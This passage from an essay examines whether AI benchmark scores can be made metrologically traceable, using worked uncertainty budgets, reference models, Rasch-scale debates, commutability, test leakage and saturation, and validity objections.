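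In the invented example, the evaluator could run such a model on the 400 items every month, five times each. If its run-to-run variance is the same as the tested model's, the difference between two monthly scores has a standard uncertainty of √2 × 0.64, or 0.9 points. The choice of items does not add to this uncertainty because the items are the same each month. A change of more than about 1.8 points would suggest that something in the set-up had changed, such as the judge or a software package.

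When METR expanded its task set in January 2026 and changed the software for running the tasks, the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11 per cent (METR, 2026). Since the changes went in both directions, no single correction factor could convert old results into new ones. The comparison understates the effect of an entirely new set of tasks, because the old and new measurements share 1,707 runs and 155 tasks, out of 170 in the old set and 228 in the new one (*Within-task hazards of AI agents*, 2026).

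Before a frozen model could serve as a reference for other laboratories, an institute would have to certify its accuracy. An evaluator could then measure the model's accuracy, compare the result with the certified value and correct for the difference. AITE partly meets this need, because its example model is open source and has published scores with intervals. But NIST lists the model only as "Example Model 1", so other laboratories cannot tell which model to run. NIST plans to name models in its published results.

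The same weights can also give different answers on different hardware or software because of rounding differences. A certificate would have to specify the number format, software versions and settings, or include the spread across acceptable machines in its uncertainty. GPT-5, the ECI's anchor, would be a poor reference because its developer alone holds the weights and could withdraw the model or change how it runs.

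### A worked chain

A chain could combine several of these candidates. Suppose an institute keeps 10,000 secret items and a written procedure for running them. The reference is a model's accuracy on all 10,000 items under that procedure, on a stated date. The institute draws 1,300 items at random as a certified subset, which adds a standard uncertainty of 1.0 point.

The evaluator in the invented example then runs six frozen models on both the certified subset and their own 400-item set-up. The models average 2.0 points higher on the subset, so the evaluator adds 2.0 points to later results from their own set-up. The difference between the two scores varies across models with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. For a seventh model of the same kind, the correction therefore has an uncertainty of 1.4 × √(1 + 1/6), or 1.5 points.

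| Link | Standard uncertainty | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Master set to certified subset | 1.0 point | 7% |
| Certified subset to the evaluator's set-up | 1.5 points | 17% |
| The evaluator's own measurement | 3.2 points | 76% |
| Combined | 3.7 points | 100% |

The combined standard uncertainty is √(1.0² + 1.5² + 3.2²), or about 3.7 percentage points. The evaluator's result for measurand A was 70.6 ± 6.3 per cent. Converted to the master set, it becomes 72.6 ± 7.3 per cent at k = 2. As with the balance, the lowest link contributes most of the uncertainty, so a better master set would barely reduce it.

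The total of 3.2 points is cautious. If the 400 items happen to be unusually easy, the six frozen models will also score too high on them, and the correction will remove part of the error, but the total still includes that error in full. An evaluator who analysed all the results together could claim a smaller uncertainty.

Traceability makes little difference when one evaluator compares two models on the same set-up, because the errors in the certified subset and in the average correction cancel. It is more useful when two evaluators use different items. If both calibrate against the same certified subset, the subset's error cancels, and the difference between their results has a standard uncertainty of √(2 × (1.5² + 3.2²)), or 5.0 points. This uncertainty is large, but without a chain the evaluators could not tell whether a higher score came from a better model or an easier set of items.

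### Who might hold the references

Somebody has to maintain the master set, issue the certificates and repeat the calibrations. According to a note in JCGM's vocabulary, the international organization for laboratory accreditation, ILAC, looks for these elements when it confirms traceability: an unbroken chain to a national or international standard, a documented procedure and uncertainty, accredited technical competence, set intervals between calibrations, and traceability to the SI. Benchmark scores cannot be traced to the SI, but where such traceability is technically impossible, ISO/IEC 17025 accepts certified reference materials from a competent producer or the results of clearly described, agreed reference procedures.

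National metrology institutes already do this work for physical quantities. The United Kingdom's institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), leads a new Centre for AI Measurement. NPL announced it in January 2026 as part of a government fund for AI assurance, the work of finding and reducing risks before AI systems cause harm. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* scheduled the opening event for 10 November 2026. The centre's plans include methods for defining what an evaluation measures and for quantifying its uncertainty. The launch programme listed two talks by NPL scientists on measurement protocols for AI, so a reference procedure may be the centre's most natural product. The published plans do not mention certified items or models.

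In the United States, NIST has long certified reference materials and, through AITE, has a growing collection of secret test data. It also runs an online Metrology Center for AI, which lists metrics and measurement methods, including some benchmarks. NIST states that listing a method does not mean it has endorsed or validated it. A laboratory could use the list to choose a method, but the list contains no certified values for calibrating results.

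## Whether the chain can be unbroken

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "benchmark" to surveying, where it meant a groove cut into a surface to support a levelling rod, giving surveyors a reference point for heights. An AI benchmark has no comparable link to a shared reference, and critics doubt that it could have one. Each of their objections may rule out every traceability chain, rule out only a chain to general capability, or merely add uncertainty and cost.

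### Whether capability is a quantity

Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist, has argued since the 1990s that psychologists claim to measure abilities without having tested whether abilities are quantities. His argument carries over to AI models almost unchanged:

1. A property is a quantity in the full sense only if differences in it have sizes, so that one difference can be twice another.
2. Some properties have an order but no such differences, so only evidence can show whether a property is a quantity.
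3. Test scores are evidence of an order. Psychologists assumed the rest when they attached numbers to it.
4. Nobody is therefore entitled to say that one gain in ability is twice as large as another.

The usual reply starts from a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. Like the simple mixed model for benchmark items, it sets the log-odds of success equal to ability minus difficulty. Two AI models one unit apart in ability might pass one item 73 and 50 per cent of the time and a harder item 50 and 27 per cent of the time. Their odds of success differ by a factor of 2.7 on every item, so the comparison does not depend on which items the benchmark includes. Researchers can test this condition because real results can violate it.

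Mari and the psychometrician Mark Wilson have presented Rasch's model to metrologists as a basis for measuring human abilities. The metrologist Leslie Pendrill and the psychometrician William Fisher have made similar proposals. A favourite example is the Lexile scale, which many American schools use for reading. A formula calculates a text's difficulty from the length of its sentences and how common its words are. The designers fixed the scale by setting beginners' primers at 200 and an encyclopedia at 1,200. A reader whose measure equals the text's should understand about 75 per cent of it. A reader 250 units higher should understand about 90 per cent, and one 250 units lower about 50 per cent, so each additional 250 units triples the odds of understanding. Because the formula predicts difficulty, publishers can write new tests on the same scale without reusing old questions.

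Nguyen and Fithian call the Lexile scale a forerunner of METR's time horizon, although the time a task takes humans is an imperfect predictor of how difficult it is for AI systems.

Michell answers that the distances in Rasch's model come from randomness. Suppose an AI model always passed the items below its ability and always failed those above it. Its results would contain no random error, but they would show only the model's place in the order of items. It seems odd that removing error would also remove the evidence of a quantity. One possible reply is that ability may show in the probabilities of passing items, just as the strength of a radioactive source shows in its random decays. Even so, the amount of randomness differs between AI models and changes with the temperature setting. If one model's probability of passing falls more steeply with difficulty than another's, the gap between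 the two depends on the item, and Rasch's condition fails.

The evidence for the order of AI models is better than the evidence for the distances between them. According to *Frontier Lag*, the Epoch Capabilities Index and the ratings from Chatbot Arena put models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Rasch's condition has less support. Nguyen and Fithian found that ability and difficulty do not completely describe how an AI system performs on a task, so their model lets repeated runs of the same task be more alike than ability and difficulty alone would predict. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses Rasch's model to calibrate items and also reports deviations from it, possibly because the items test several abilities.

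Some traits lack even an order in which more always means a better chance of success. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats capabilities as having this order, but propensities need a hill-shaped curve because success is likeliest within a certain range. For example, a model can be too cautious or too bold for a task.

Metrologists measure some quantities that have no unit, such as Rockwell hardness. JCGM's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2023), a draft of the fourth edition, classifies a property as a quantity if its values have ratios, differences or only an order. A later draft, ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), also classifies ordinal properties as quantities. However, a standard uncertainty in points has no meaning on a purely ordinal scale. An evaluator could instead state the probability that one model really ranks above another.

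Michell's argument therefore allows a traceability chain to a pass rate, which is a ratio of counts, or to an ordinal scale that a procedure defines. It rules out a chain to amounts of general capability until somebody shows that differences in capability have sizes.

### Marks that only name a class

A single mark contains even less information, because it only puts an output into a class. Metrologists call a property nominal if its values can only be the same or different, as with blood groups. Whether nominal properties belong in metrology is controversial. JCGM's working group received a comment through ISO, the international standards organization, requesting a definition of quantity that would include them. The group refused because the change would contradict "a century-long tradition".

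The 2023 draft extended the definition of metrology to nominal properties, but the 2026 draft returns to the old one. Both drafts add a chapter on nominal properties, which people *examine* rather than measure, and the results can have *examination traceability*. According to the minutes in JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the committee decided in January to put the text to a vote and leave substantive technical comments for a later edition. ISO's ballot ran from April to July.

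JCGM gives the example of identifying a fish species by comparing its DNA with a reference database, with a stated risk of misclassification. In the invented example, the 300 outputs that experts labelled serve as the database, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity describe the risk of a wrong mark. The share of outputs in the class "pass" is then an ordinary quantity.

The traceability chain breaks if competent people cannot agree on how to classify outputs. If experts split evenly on whether a poem is good, there is no reference classification to check the judge against. The objection holds for such tasks, and their scores cannot be traced to quality, though an evaluator could still measure how often a stated group of people approves of the outputs.

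### Reference models that differ from new ones

In laboratory medicine, a reference material is commutable if the relation between different methods' results is the same for the material as for real samples. Suppose two methods of measuring cholesterol agree on fresh blood from patients, but the second reads 0.5 units too high on processed serum. The serum is not commutable for these methods. If a laboratory calibrates both methods with it, the laboratory will subtract 0.5 units from every patient's result on the second method, and the two methods will no longer agree on patients' blood.

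In the worked chain, the six frozen models correspond to the serum, the two sets of items to the methods, and new models to the patients. A formula from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) separates the differences that calibration can correct from those it cannot. If y is an agent's score on a full benchmark and x its score on a subset of the tasks,

x = αy + β + ε

Here α and β stretch and shift all agents' scores in the same way, so an evaluator can estimate and correct for them. The remainder ε differs between agents. If α is positive and ε is small, the subset preserves the ranking even when the scores change. In the worked chain, ε had a standard deviation of 1.4 points across the six frozen models. A new kind of model could have a much larger ε.

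Test designers study a similar effect called differential item functioning, in which people of equal ability from two groups have different chances of answering an item correctly. For instance, a maths question about cricket scores may be harder for children who have never seen the game.

Land and Bikel looked for an equivalent effect in language models. They kept the item parameters fixed and re-estimated each model's ability on each group of items. Reward models, which score answers, did better on comparisons of human preference than on factual questions. Their ability on a group of items typically differed from their overall ability by 0.2 to 0.5. For an item with a slope of 1 and no guessing, this difference would change a 50 per cent chance of success by 5 to 12 percentage points.

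Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, found both good and bad transfer. They calibrated items on 17 models, then ranked four others using about 2 per cent of the items, and ordered about seven in every eight pairs correctly. However, the 17 usually included related models from the same developers as the four.

In a harder test, Balkır and colleagues calibrated a fixed subset of items on OpenAI, Meta and Google models and used it to rank three models from other families. The ranking was correct for five of nine combinations of dataset and metric. It was roughly reversed for both metrics on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and nothing in the results indicated the error. The evidence is weak, because a random ranking of three models is exactly reversed one time in six. Still, a subset that works within known families may fail outside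 them.

Other studies made smaller changes and found better transfer:

- In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, leaving one model out of the calibration moved its estimated ability by at most 0.08 in log-odds, or about 2 points near a score of 50 per cent. The calibration groups overlapped heavily, so this does not show what an entirely different group would give.
- Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, selected difficult questions with some models and tested a model they had left out. The left-out models kept their order from the full set, except for two that were less than a point apart.
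- *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes tests of items that researchers selected with results in one language and used in another. Arithmetic items transferred well, with median correlations of 0.95 to 0.96, but items from MMLU transferred less well. Swahili was the most isolated language.

Transfer from people to AI systems is a larger step. Romero and colleagues acknowledge the objection that difficulty may work too differently in the two groups for a common scale to be realistic. They cite earlier results in which measures of difficulty predicted AI performance well on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, but this may not hold for harder tasks.

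Medical laboratories check commutability by testing patient samples and the reference material with the same methods. An institute could similarly run a few new models from each developer on both the certified subset and the local items. If these tests suggested an extra standard uncertainty of 3 points for models from a new family, the total for the worked chain would rise from 3.7 to √(3.7² + 3²), or about 4.8 points. Poor commutability therefore adds uncertainty to the chain if evaluators can estimate its size. If nobody has tested any model of the new kind, the evaluator has no basis for the correction and the chain does not extend to that model.

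### References that leak and saturate

A reference has to keep its value for as long as people use it, but benchmark items leak into training data and become too easy as models improve. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, the best score was about 5 per cent at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version.

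Easier benchmarks can saturate even faster. Huang and colleagues chose their questions about everyday life in Taiwan so that seven then-current models would score between 47 and 75 per cent. Within six weeks, newer models had scored above 75 per cent, and the best of the 108 models now on the leaderboard scores 91.6 per cent.

Physical standards do not last forever either, so WHO's laboratories compare each new batch of a reference material with the old one. An institute could do the same for benchmarks by running frozen models on both the old items and their replacements.

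Leakage is easier for this method to handle. A frozen model without internet access cannot learn a leaked answer, so its certified score on the old items remains valid. The institute can write new items to the same specification and use the frozen models to estimate any difference in difficulty.

Saturation requires harder items, so accuracy on the new set is a different measurand. To connect the two sets, the institute needs a common scale of ability, and Michell's objection then applies to the link as well. The link also needs models that score well away from 0 and 100 per cent on both sets. With one run on each of n independent items, the standard uncertainty of a score's log-odds is about 1/√(np(1 − p)). For 400 items this gives:

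| Score | Standard uncertainty in log-odds |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.10 |
| 97.6% | 0.33 |

When scores rise as fast as they did on FrontierMath, the institute has to make the comparison with models released in between, while the old set can still distinguish them.

Each replacement of the test set adds uncertainty. If each adds 0.1 in log-odds and the errors are independent, four replacements together add 0.2, or about 5 points near a score of 50 per cent. This affects comparisons between a new model and one from several years ago. Two new models tested on the current set share the error, so it largely cancels in the difference between their scores.

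A reference can also disappear because a company controls part of it. *The Benchmark Trap* reports that RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test of offensive language, relies on Perspective, a scoring service that will soon close. To preserve the link, somebody has to score the same outputs with Perspective and its replacement while both are available.

Independent custody of the test problems matters too. *The Benchmark Trap* also reports that OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, and that OpenAI and the benchmark's developer kept this secret until OpenAI released its o3 model. They agreed only verbally that OpenAI would not train on the problems. An institute that certifies scores for competing developers would need written rules on access.

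### Models that change without notice

A company can update a hosted model without announcing it. A customer who reads last month's certificate may then be using a different model from the one that was measured, and nobody outside the company can repeat the original measurement.

A later change to a hosted model does not make the original result untraceable, because traceability is a property of a result, not of an object. If a weight loses a chip of metal, its earlier calibration certificate is still correct about the weight as it was, but no longer describes the weight in use. Laboratories deal with drift by dating certificates and repeating calibrations, and evaluators can likewise date the scores of hosted models and repeat the evaluations.

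The monthly check with a frozen model helps identify the cause of a score change if the evaluator runs the hosted model alongside it. The hosted model's change minus the frozen model's change combines four scores, each with a run-to-run uncertainty of 0.64 points, so its standard uncertainty is √4 × 0.64, or about 1.3 points. If the hosted model's score has moved by 5 points and the frozen model's has not, the company has probably changed the hosted model or the way it runs. If both scores have moved by 5 points, the evaluator should first check the test set-up.

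The average score may barely change when an update improves some answers and spoils others, so the evaluator should also compare results item by item. Neither check will detect changes in behaviour that the items do not test. Testing more often shortens the time that an update can go unnoticed, but it costs more. A fixed version with a published identifier would avoid most of the problem.

A set-up can also differ from its documentation. Huang and colleagues found that until 14 October 2026 their public leaderboard did not follow the scoring rule in their protocol. The protocol counted an answer as wrong if it was not in the required format, but the leaderboard searched such answers for an option letter. As a result, the models that ignored the format most often received the most lenient marks. The documentation for a traceability chain through those scores would have described the wrong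 scoring procedure.

### Traceable results that measure the wrong thing

A tape measure can give the size of a person's head with full traceability to the metre, but the result is not a measurement of intelligence. JCGM's definition of traceability requires a result to be connected to a reference. It does not require validity, which depends on whether the result supports the conclusion that somebody wants to draw.

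Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, call for a new discipline of "model metrology", largely because benchmarks have poor validity. They compare AI evaluation to early microscopy, when scientists built their own instruments, and want specialists to take over the work. But they do not want a universal scale, because they think general capabilities are poorly defined and tests of them are weak evidence of performance in real use.

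Saxon and colleagues give the example of Air Canada, which a Canadian court held liable for a discount its chatbot had invented. They presume that the chatbot ran on a GPT model, and they doubt that general benchmark results could have predicted the failure. They want tests limited to a concrete task that generate new cases each time and let customers insert their own rules. For an airline, a language model could play pranksters and stranded travellers while a program checks the chatbot's replies against company policy.

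Such tests would improve validity but make traceability harder. Two airlines with different policies have different measurands, and when cases are newly generated, there is no fixed set of items to certify. The program that generates the cases could still serve as a reference procedure if its developers fixed the version and measured how much scores vary between generated sets.

Perrier puts more weight on comparability across models, tasks and research groups. He proposes a theory of AI measurement that combines metrology, psychometrics and the mathematics of scales. Researchers would first define a relation such as "at least as capable as" and then check whether numbers can represent it. If model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no single scale can represent all three results. Perrier points out that engineering methods of risk analysis need variables whose scale type is known. His paper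 outlines a programme but does not provide a finished scale.

Other critics think that better measurement would not solve the main problem. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 critical studies and concluded that no benchmark is neutral, because its designers must make value judgements about what counts as safe or true. These judgements can have legal effects, since the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. *The Benchmark Trap* adds that benchmarks bring prestige and influence to well-funded laboratories, and that they remain just as important even though their flaws are widely known. On this view, a certificate from a national institute could make matters worse by giving a badly chosen test more authority.

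That danger is real, but the argument is stronger against careless use of benchmarks than against traceability. A regulator who abandoned benchmarks would still need evidence about models, and *The Benchmark Trap* acknowledges the lack of a better alternative so far. A traceability chain also requires somebody to publish a precise definition of what is being measured, which critics can then challenge. Whether that quantity is worth measuring is a separate question, and the institute could gather evidence on it by checking whether reference scores predict results in actual use. Affected people should also have a say in what the institute certifies.

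### What each objection rules out

None of the objections rules out every traceability chain. How strong they are depends on whether the chain is meant to end at accuracy on a defined set of tasks or at general capability.

| Objection | Accuracy on defined tasks | General capability |
|---|---|---|
| Capability may have only an order | No effect on a pass rate | Bars claims about amounts but permits a ranking |
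| Marks only name classes | Bars a chain if experts cannot agree on the classes | Same |
| New models differ from reference models | Adds uncertainty, or bars a chain for untested kinds of model | Same, and rankings may depend on the items |
| References leak and saturate | Adds the cost and uncertainty of replacement | Also requires a common scale for harder items |
| Hosted models change | Adds the cost of repeated tests | Same |
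| The score may measure the wrong thing | Requires separate evidence of validity | Bars a chain until people agree on a definition |

The last entry is the most serious obstacle to a chain that ends at general capability. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability, explains that a higher score can mean better average performance, greater ability on an estimated scale, or mastery of more skills from a list. These quantities are not directly comparable. An institute could build a reference for one of them, but a result traceable to that reference would not be traceable to the others.
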